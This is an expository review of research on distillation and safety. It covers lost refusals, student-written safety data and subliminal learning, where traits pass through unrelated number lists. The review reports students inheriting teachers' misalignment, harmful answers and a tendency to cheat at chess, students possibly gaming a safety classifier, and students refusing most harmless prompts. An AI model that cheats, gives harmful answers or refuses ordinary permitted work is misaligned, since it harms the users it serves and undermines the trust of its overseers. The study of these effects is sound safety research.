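A student that complies with a request has diverged from its teacher only if the teacher would have refused, so it matters which models served as teachers. Budathoki and colleagues describe the teachers as standard instruction-tuned models, but one of their tables labels them as fine-tuned. The scores on ordinary tasks in that table are also well above those of the standard models.

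This matters most for Gemma, because fine-tuning the 9-billion-parameter model on the same data with the chat template raised its own SORRY-Bench rate from 12.1 to 46.4 percent. If that model was the teacher, the student's rate of 51.4 percent mostly reflects behaviour copied from it. The LLaMA result is better evidence that a student diverged from its teacher, because even after the same fine-tuning, the larger LLaMA model answered only 15.7 percent of the harmful requests on HarmBench, while its student answered 39.8 percent.

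In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) report that a general model's unsafe responses rose from 46 to 86 percent after it was trained on a medical model's ordinary answers. But the medical teacher itself gave unsafe responses 66 percent of the time.

### Reasoning without the teacher's restraint

A student can also copy a teacher's conclusions without explaining them as carefully. *DART* (Pan, Liang et al., 2026) trained models to decide whether a question about demographic groups requires recognizing a real difference between them. For example, a Catholic diocese may favour Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, but a manager should not consider ethnicity when hiring a software engineer. The teacher, DeepSeek-Chat, wrote a short explanation for each of 4,800 training questions.

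Distillation raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama student from 39.0 to 68.2 percent. But on 26.8 percent of test questions, the distilled student's explanations were more harmful than the original student's. They elaborated on harmful content, accepted a prejudiced assumption or missed a harm that the original student had pointed out. The teacher's explanations had these faults on 2.0 percent of questions. Pan and colleagues suggest that distillation may transfer explicit knowledge of a task but lose the implicit constraints that keep the teacher's answers safe.

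This is only a hypothesis, and some of the teacher's constraints were explicit. Its prompt included the correct answer and an instruction not to repeat hateful material, while the student had neither. A student trained on the correct labels without the teacher's explanations also became more toxic. Its median toxicity score rose by 3.7 percent, compared with 7.1 percent after distillation, though all these scores were very small.

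Pan and colleagues then had the teacher write safer explanations for the 435 faulty cases and trained the student on them. This reduced the faulty cases to 119 without lowering accuracy. But the 435 cases came from the test set, so the student had apparently trained on some of the questions used to measure its improvement. Giving the teacher stricter safety instructions from the start reduced the initial faulty cases to 182, but accuracy on questions where groups should get equal treatment fell from 71.6 to 59.6 percent.

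Some lost refusals are harmless. On 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education, refusals fell from 34.3 percent in the original model to 3.0 percent after the full procedure, while the share of answers that handled group differences appropriately rose from 39.8 to 77.5 percent.

### Three possible causes

A student might refuse less than its teacher for any of these reasons:

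- The distillation set contained no refusals, so the student had none to copy.
- Training erased refusals that the student had already learned.
- The student's inductive biases led it to draw the boundary between safe and harmful requests in a different place.

Researchers could test whether missing refusals are the cause by adding the teacher's refusals to an otherwise identical distillation set. They could test whether training erased the student's existing refusal behaviour by fine-tuning the same student without a teacher, and by distilling a student that never learned to refuse. Testing for inductive bias requires the two-student comparison from the introduction, on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests.

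Budathoki and colleagues ran only the fine-tuning control. On SORRY-Bench, fine-tuning caused about as much loss as distillation, which supports erasure and suggests that the loss did not require the teacher. On HarmBench, distillation caused more loss than fine-tuning in two of the three families. Missing refusals alone cannot explain the size of the loss, because the training sets for both templates lacked them. But none of the experiments added refusals or used a student without safety training, so they do not show whether including refusals would have prevented the loss. The three families also had different teachers as well as different students, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the students' biases.

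### Safety data written by the student

If ordinary training erases refusals, a developer can add some to the training data, but someone has to write them. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had the student write its own. They gave a frozen copy of the student harmful prompts, with an added instruction saying that the prompt was harmful and that the model should refuse, and recorded its reasoning and answers. A separate safety classifier removed unsafe answers. The student then trained on the rest without that instruction, along with its own answers to harmless prompts.

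Lee and colleagues argue that the student's own refusals require the smallest change to its behaviour. Let $q_0$ be the original student's distribution over answers to a prompt, $\alpha$ the probability that its answer is safe, and $q_0^+$ the same distribution restricted to safe answers. For any distribution $r$ that contains only safe answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q_0)=-\ln\alpha+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q_0^+)$$

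If the student gives a safe answer one time in ten, the first term is 2.3 whatever the source of the new answers. The second term is zero only if the new answers follow the student's own distribution of safe answers. The instruction to refuse shifts that distribution somewhat, so the advantage over a teacher's answers is not guaranteed.

The table shows results for Qwen3 students. The harmless prompts come from XSTest, a set of safe requests that look dangerous. The reasoning score is the average of four benchmarks.

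| Student | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmless prompts refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 68.4 → 40.4% | 5.2 → 6.4% | 45.0 → 44.0 |
| 1.7B | 52.7 → 28.7% | 1.2 → 2.0% | 64.9 → 64.4 |
| 4B | 38.2 → 9.6% | 0.8 → 2.8% | 74.5 → 77.2 |
| 8B | 35.1 → 9.1% | 0.4 → 1.2% | 76.1 → 78.4 |

The same classifier family filtered the training data and judged the harmful answers, so the students may partly have learned to satisfy that classifier. The method also requires a student that can recognize harm when prompted. It worked less well for the smallest student, which still answered 40 percent of harmful requests.

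Training on safe answers from a strong teacher did not always make the student safer. SafeChain, an earlier method, uses the same prompts with answers from the 685-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1. After this training, the 8B student's share of harmful answers on the StrongReject benchmark rose from 4.5 to 39.0 percent. Training with ThinkSafe instead lowered it to 0.3 percent.

Which model wrote the answers explains only part of this difference. Lee and colleagues also let the student write answers without an instruction to refuse, and followed SafeChain's rule of keeping a prompt only if all five sampled answers were safe. They averaged three measures of harmful answers and the refusal rate on harmless prompts, so a lower score is better. The 8B student scored 19.6 at the start, 29.4 after training on R1's answers, 21.3 after training on its own and 4.5 with ThinkSafe. If the student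 answers a prompt safely half the time, all five answers will be safe only 3 percent of the time, so the rule mostly keeps prompts that need no further training.

Matching the teacher's size to the student's did not prevent harm to other abilities. The 1.7B Qwen student's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points when it learned from safety data written by a DeepSeek model of similar size. Teacher-written data still made the student safer in some cases. On an 8B DeepSeek student, STAR-1 had a combined average of 13.6, compared with 19.1 for ThinkSafe (lower is safer). But the STAR-1 student refused 12.0 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6 percent for ThinkSafe, and was weaker at reasoning.

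### When the student refuses too much

A distillation set that contains only refusals has the opposite ambiguity, because a student can fit it by refusing everything. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Safety for Whom?* when they trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics.

The study started with ThinkSafe's method, which failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 19.9 percent of the study's roughly 40,000 harmful prompts. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.2 percent. Training the student on the completed set of refusals raised its refusal rate on the targeted requests from 9.5 to 84.8 percent. Its average rate of unsafe answers on three general benchmarks also fell from 26.3 percent to almost zero. However, it refused 74 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts,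 up from 2 percent, so much of its apparent safety came from a general tendency to refuse.

Training on answers to harmless prompts reduced the problem, especially when the student had written the answers. In a separate comparison, replacing another model's answers with the student's own cut refusals on XSTest from 15.2 to 5.2 percent. López-Ávila and colleagues also wrote pairs of prompts on the same subject, one harmful and one harmless. In a held-out set, training on these pairs reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 32.9 to 4.2 percent, while refusals of harmful prompts fell only from 91.9 to 87.7 percent. The datasets also differed in other ways, so these comparisons do not show the exact effect of each change.

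### On-policy distillation as a remedy

On-policy distillation should disturb the student's other abilities less than training on fixed answers does, though it can also pass on unwanted traits, as the next section describes. Lee and colleagues tried a version in which the 0.6B student, instructed to refuse harmful prompts, acted as its own teacher. This version scored 28.9 on their combined safety average, compared with 29.7 for ThinkSafe, and was slightly better at reasoning. But it took 37.2 hours, compared with about 3 for ThinkSafe.

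Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, reduced harmful answers using only 100 harmful prompts. They made a teacher by adding a refusal direction to the student's own internal signals. They then found 50 tokens that this change made much more likely, such as "sorry" and "illegal", and applied the distillation loss only to those tokens. Applying the loss to the whole vocabulary did more damage to mathematics and coding. With the restricted loss, the average rate of harmful answers across seven benchmarks fell from 4.6 to 1.5 percent for a 7B Qwen student, with no loss in general ability, but only from 3.8 to 3.5 percent for an 8B Llama student.

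The teacher refuses nearly everything, including 95 to 100 percent of 805 harmless requests. The four students refused 1.2 to 4.0 percent of these requests, close to their rates before training. They learned from the teacher only on harmful prompts and kept their original behaviour on others, as intended. The harmless requests were mostly ordinary questions, so this test is easier than XSTest. The method also needs a student that can already refuse requests.

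On-policy training can make a student refuse too often. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless requests. The teacher refused 17.5 percent of the harmless ones. The student moved towards the teacher's refusal rates on both kinds of request when the loss compared the two models one token at a time, but it refused nearly all the harmless requests when the loss was applied to whole answers.

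The reason is that the whole-answer loss favours openings after which the student and teacher already agree. If $p(v)$ is the teacher's probability for the next token $v$, and $D(v)$ is the KL divergence between student and teacher over the rest of the answer, then this loss pushes the student towards

$$\bar p(v)\propto p(v)\,e^{-D(v)}$$

Refusals are short and formulaic, so $D$ is small after an opening such as "Sorry". Suppose the teacher has a 17.5 percent chance of refusing, and the two models differ by 0.05 per token on average. A 20-token refusal then has $D=1$ and a 120-token answer has $D=6$, so the loss pushes the student towards refusing 97 percent of the time. This pressure would fade if the student learned to match the teacher's long answers, but a student that refuses nearly everything rarely writes long answers to learn from.

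This experiment comes close to the control for inductive bias, because only the training objective changed while the student, teacher and prompts stayed the same. Neither missing refusals nor a lack of harmless examples can explain the result. The student could already answer many of the harmless requests, so its refusals were not caused by a loss of capability.

The direction of the KL divergence may also matter when a student has almost stopped refusing. If the teacher gives a refusal opening a probability of 90 percent and the student gives it 0.1 percent, the forward divergence pushes that probability up about a hundred times harder than the reverse divergence, because the reverse divergence weights each token by the student's probability. Strauss and colleagues confirmed this difference with unfamiliar programming functions, not with lost refusals. In their refusal experiment, both directions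 worked when they applied the loss one token at a time.

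## Traits passed on through unrelated data

The students in earlier sections often diverged from their teachers on inputs missing from the distillation set, but a student can also come to resemble its teacher on a subject that never appears in its training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues found this in language models and call it subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they instructed a teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained more than numbers, then trained a student on the rest, and the student came to prefer owls too.

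Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Owls* that a teacher's preference for an animal passed between copies of one base model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) followed the same procedure in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, with 30,000 number lists per animal. When the teacher's preference came from a prompt, their Llama students named the teacher's animal in almost 100 percent of answers. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), such experiments can't show whether the student has acquired the preference or only the concept of the animal.

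### The first-order argument

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect this when teacher and student start from the same weights. Zhang and Chen (2026) write out its main step in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\Delta$ the small change that gave the teacher its trait. The matrix $J$ records how much each output on the distillation inputs changes when each weight changes slightly, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. With squared loss, one gradient step of size $\eta$ moves the student's weights by

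$$\delta=\eta J^{\top}J\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The inner product is never negative, whatever the distillation inputs are, so the student's step either points partly in the direction of the teacher's change or is at right angles to it.

This has a consequence off distribution. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step on some loss $L$, such as its error on questions about favourite animals, so that $\Delta=-\varepsilon\nabla L$. The student's step then changes the same loss by

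$$\nabla L\cdot\delta=-\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\le 0$$

To first order, copying the teacher's numbers cannot make the student worse at the teacher's animal questions and usually makes the student better at them. The exception is when $J\Delta$ is zero, meaning the teacher's change had no effect on its numbers. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) identifies a similar exception in a version of the argument for a single training example.

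For example, a teacher and student might each have two weights, $a$ and $b$, that start at 0. A model's preference for owls is $a$, and its tendency to write even numbers is $a+b$. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its $a$ to 1 and leaves its $b$ at 0, so its tendency to write even numbers also rises to 1. Training the student only to match that tendency changes both of its weights equally. Each ends at 0.5, so the student acquires half the teacher's preference for owls from numbers alone.

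The guarantee covers only the loss the teacher was trained on. If the same model's politeness is $a-2b$, the teacher's politeness rises to 1 but the student's falls to $-0.5$. A student can therefore move towards its teacher on one trait and away from it on another, even when both started with the same weights.

### Different weights and large steps

Suppose a second base model's preference for owls is also $a$, but its tendency to write even numbers is $b-a$. Training it to match the same teacher gives $a=-0.5$ and $b=0.5$, so its preference for owls falls. In general, a student with different weights has its own matrix $J_S$, and its step is $\eta J_S^{\top}(z_T-z_S)$, where $z_T$ and $z_S$ are the teacher's and student's outputs. The difference $z_T-z_S$ now includes every way the two base models differ, as well as the trait, so the step is not guaranteed to point towards the trait. If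 the models differ in size, their weights cannot be compared one by one.

Some evidence suggests that the links between animals and numbers are arbitrary. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The preference moved 1.9 times as far as without the noise in Gemma and 1.3 times as far in Llama, whereas the noise should have weakened the links if they reflected meaning. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on random numbers without a teacher, and changed the models' favourite animal by leaving certain numbers out of the loss. They chose these numbers using a first-order prediction of each one's effect. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between runs of the same training recipe with different random seeds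 or data orders.

Large weight changes are a problem for the argument even when the starting weights match, because $J$ changes as the weights move. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theory covers one step from the shared weights and guarantees nothing about later steps. In one of Zhang and Chen's experiments, a teacher learned to classify handwritten digits. The student, a copy of the untrained network, learned to match six extra outputs of the teacher on random noise and also became able to classify digits. As the researchers raised the teacher's learning rate and its weights moved further, the student's accuracy rose at first and then fell. The argument also assumes that the student matches the teacher's outputs directly, whereas most language-model experiments use sampled and filtered text.

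A student's architecture affects how much of a trait it acquires. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing. They then trained students only to copy the teachers' digit outputs on pictures of digits. Each student started from the weights its teacher had before learning the confusion. A fully connected network with four hidden units made the error about 41 percent as often as its teacher, and a simulated quantum network about 95 percent as often. Convolutional networks hardly acquired it. The researchers attribute these differences to how much of the relevant weight change shows up in the digit outputs. In the two-weight example, that share is one half.

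The optimizer may also affect whether a student acquires the teacher's trait, although neither Adam nor LoRA is essential. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that students trained with plain gradient descent reached a similarly low loss to those trained with Adam but did not acquire the trait. That would be a clear case of a student's inductive bias determining what it learns off distribution. The same paper reports no transfer when all the weights were trained instead of a LoRA correction. Later work on a smaller model found transfer when training all the weights with plain gradient descent, at a much higher learning rate.

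### Transfer between different models

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo also tested whether the teacher and student need to share a base model. They used small language models that had been pretrained but not trained for chat. They fine-tuned each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, had it write number lists, and trained students on 10,000 of these lists. They then measured the probability that the student gave to the chosen animal in new sentences of the same kind.

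The table's first six rows cover Pythia models and comparisons between Pythia and other models, and the last four cover OLMo models. "Initial weights" are a model's random weights before pretraining. Two models with the same initial weights but different pretraining data therefore have different weights when distillation starts.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise among those runs, in points |
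|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures, Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
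| Both different | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every condition, so none of these shared properties is necessary. This is consistent with the first-order argument, which only gives a condition under which transfer should occur. Transfer was far weaker between different models, though. Sharing initial weights helped more than sharing the order of the data in Pythia, but made no detectable difference in OLMo.

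The medians include only runs that beat every control. Across architectures, 86 percent of runs did not, so the typical effect there is smaller than 2.5 points.

### How the controls work

Training on number lists can change a model's favourite animal even when the teacher has no preference. Tang and colleagues therefore trained control students on lists from the original base model, using the same range of training settings. In one set of Pythia controls, the average probability of "dog" varied between 0.5 and 1.4 percent depending on the length of training. The median rise for Pythia models that shared neither initial weights nor data order was 0.8 percentage points, about as large as that variation. A comparison of one student with one control could easily hide such an effect or suggest one that isn't there.

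To avoid this, the researchers took the highest probability that any control reached under any settings, for each pair of base models and each animal, and counted how many students of biased teachers exceeded it. To estimate how many would do so by luck, they grouped runs with the same pair of models and the same settings, randomly chose one run in each group to count as the control, and redid the count. They repeated this 20,000 times. Across architectures, 774 students exceeded every control, whereas the random relabelling produced more than 229 only about 5 percent of the time.

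This test is good at detecting an effect that appears in a minority of runs, which an average might hide. It is weak evidence of how often transfer would occur in practice, because the researchers deliberately tried many settings. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language modelling.

The same teacher can also have a large effect on one student and almost none on another, depending on how far each student's pretraining has gone. Tang and colleagues repeated the distillation with models saved at different points in pretraining, this time training students on the teachers' probabilities. Teachers saved after 2,000 steps passed their preference to students saved much later. When the later models taught the earlier ones, the teachers had stronger preferences but passed on almost nothing.

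Researchers only partly understand which properties of the number lists transmit a trait. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random draws that matched only how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. These lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling a teacher's numbers sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, so the properties that matter seem to depend on the model.

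### Misalignment under on-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, a teacher's hidden traits can pass to the student even though the student writes the training text. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, even after they removed text that mentioned the target animal. The student still had access to the teacher's probabilities for words such as "bear" at each position. When the researchers took animal names out of the loss in a related experiment, transfer between copies of one model fell sharply, and transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one almost disappeared. Much of this transfer is therefore easier to explain than transfer through number lists, because the trait was present in the teacher's probabilities, though not in the text.

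Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested a more worrying trait, misalignment, in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They fine-tuned chat models to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, and used them as teachers. The students started from the original, well-behaved models and trained on 240 harmless prompts. In the two off-policy methods, the researchers first removed any misaligned answers the teacher had written. In the on-policy method, the teacher supplied only the probability of each token the student had written. The table gives the percentage of test answers that were coherent but misaligned.

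| Model | Teacher | Student trained on teacher's text | Off-policy, teacher's full probabilities | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1 | 29.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5 | 26.3 | 36.0 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8 | 27.1 | 39.7 | 38.9 |

On-policy distillation passed on about as much misalignment as training on the teacher's full probabilities, and more than training on the teacher's text. Removing misaligned answers from the student's own writing before each update discarded 15 to 20 percent of them but didn't help. So on-policy distillation can restore lost abilities, as earlier sections described, but it is safe only if the teacher is.

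The prompts were harmless but related to the trait, since they asked for advice, tutoring, critiques and summaries, the same four tasks the researchers had used to misalign the teachers. Transfer was much weaker when the researchers used mathematics problems instead, with over six times as many examples per pass. On-policy Llama students gave misaligned answers 24.5 percent of the time after training on the mathematics problems, compared with 67.2 percent after training on the general prompts and 6.7 percent for the original model.

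The researchers also used separate models to write the training answers and to score them. When a model misaligned on medical tutoring did both, a Qwen student averaged 52.8 percent misaligned answers across four tests. The average was 51.7 percent when a model misaligned on sports summaries wrote the answers and the medical model scored them, and 12.8 percent when the two models swapped roles. Filtering the text can't remove a trait that the student learns from the scores.

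A judge's scores can have a similar effect in reinforcement learning. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a student acquired a judge model's preference from the scores the judge gave its answers. They detected no transfer when they built a judge with the same preference on a different model.

### Skills and conditional rules

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether subliminal learning could pass on anything more complicated than a preference. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters in a list of words, then trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions, with material about letters or spelling removed. The students' accuracy at counting rose from 27.3 to 44.1 percent, or to 59.8 percent when the researchers adapted only the attention layers of both models. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6 percent.

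In a harder test, the teacher learned to imitate a small random neural network, a function that no language model could have seen in pretraining. A student trained on the teacher's word lists and general answers, with all digits removed. Its answers explained 38 percent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92 percent for the teacher's and 27 percent for a simple linear formula. The student needed the teacher's probabilities to do this. Training on sampled words alone taught it to answer with four numbers, but not which numbers to give.

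Letter counting did not pass to a different base model. A Nemotron student reached 9.5 percent accuracy after training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.3 percent after training on answers from an ordinary Qwen model. Direct training raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9 percent, so it could learn to count letters. A single pair of models would not reveal an effect as small and uneven as the one Tang and colleagues found across architectures.

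A tendency to cheat also passed between copies of the same model. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher toward cheating in a computer chess game by adding a fixed vector to its activations. Students trained on lists of numbers the teacher generated tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model.

### What an aligned teacher might pass on

The first-order argument applies to good traits as well as bad ones. If a developer fine-tunes a model to be safer and then distils it into a copy of the original model, the copy should move towards the safer behaviour even on inputs the distillation set doesn't cover. Using a teacher from another model family would reduce the risk of passing on a hidden flaw, but it would also lose most of this benefit.

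Askin and colleagues tested one version of this by distilling the original aligned models into students that they had misaligned through narrow fine-tuning. All three training methods reduced misaligned answers to near the original level. The teacher could restore alignment even when it scored the same harmful answers that had misaligned the student, and it could restore it to varying degrees when the training text was mathematics. This fits the first-order argument because the student's weights differed from the teacher's only by the harmful fine-tuning, so a step towards the teacher undid some of it.

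Recovering a behaviour may be much easier than acquiring it for the first time. The students had received extensive safety training before the researchers misaligned them, and ordinary fine-tuning on aligned answers in one narrow area also restored most of their good behaviour. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a student without safety training would acquire an aligned teacher's restraint from unrelated text.

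The first-order argument also gives no guarantee in some of the two-rule experiments described earlier. In self-distillation, $\Delta$ is zero, so nothing pulls the student towards the teacher's rule on untested prompts. In the off-policy runs, the teacher usually came from another model family, so the guarantee didn't apply either.

An aligned teacher's most important habits are often conditional, such as refusing a request only if it is harmful. In the closest test, another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, teachers learned to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. The researchers kept the half of the number lists most characteristic of each teacher and trained students on them, with no names or French in the lists. The students answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names, compared with 95.5 percent for the teachers, and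 never on prompts with men's names. A rule and its condition can both pass through unrelated data, but a student that refused harmful requests only a quarter as often as its teacher would not be safe to release.
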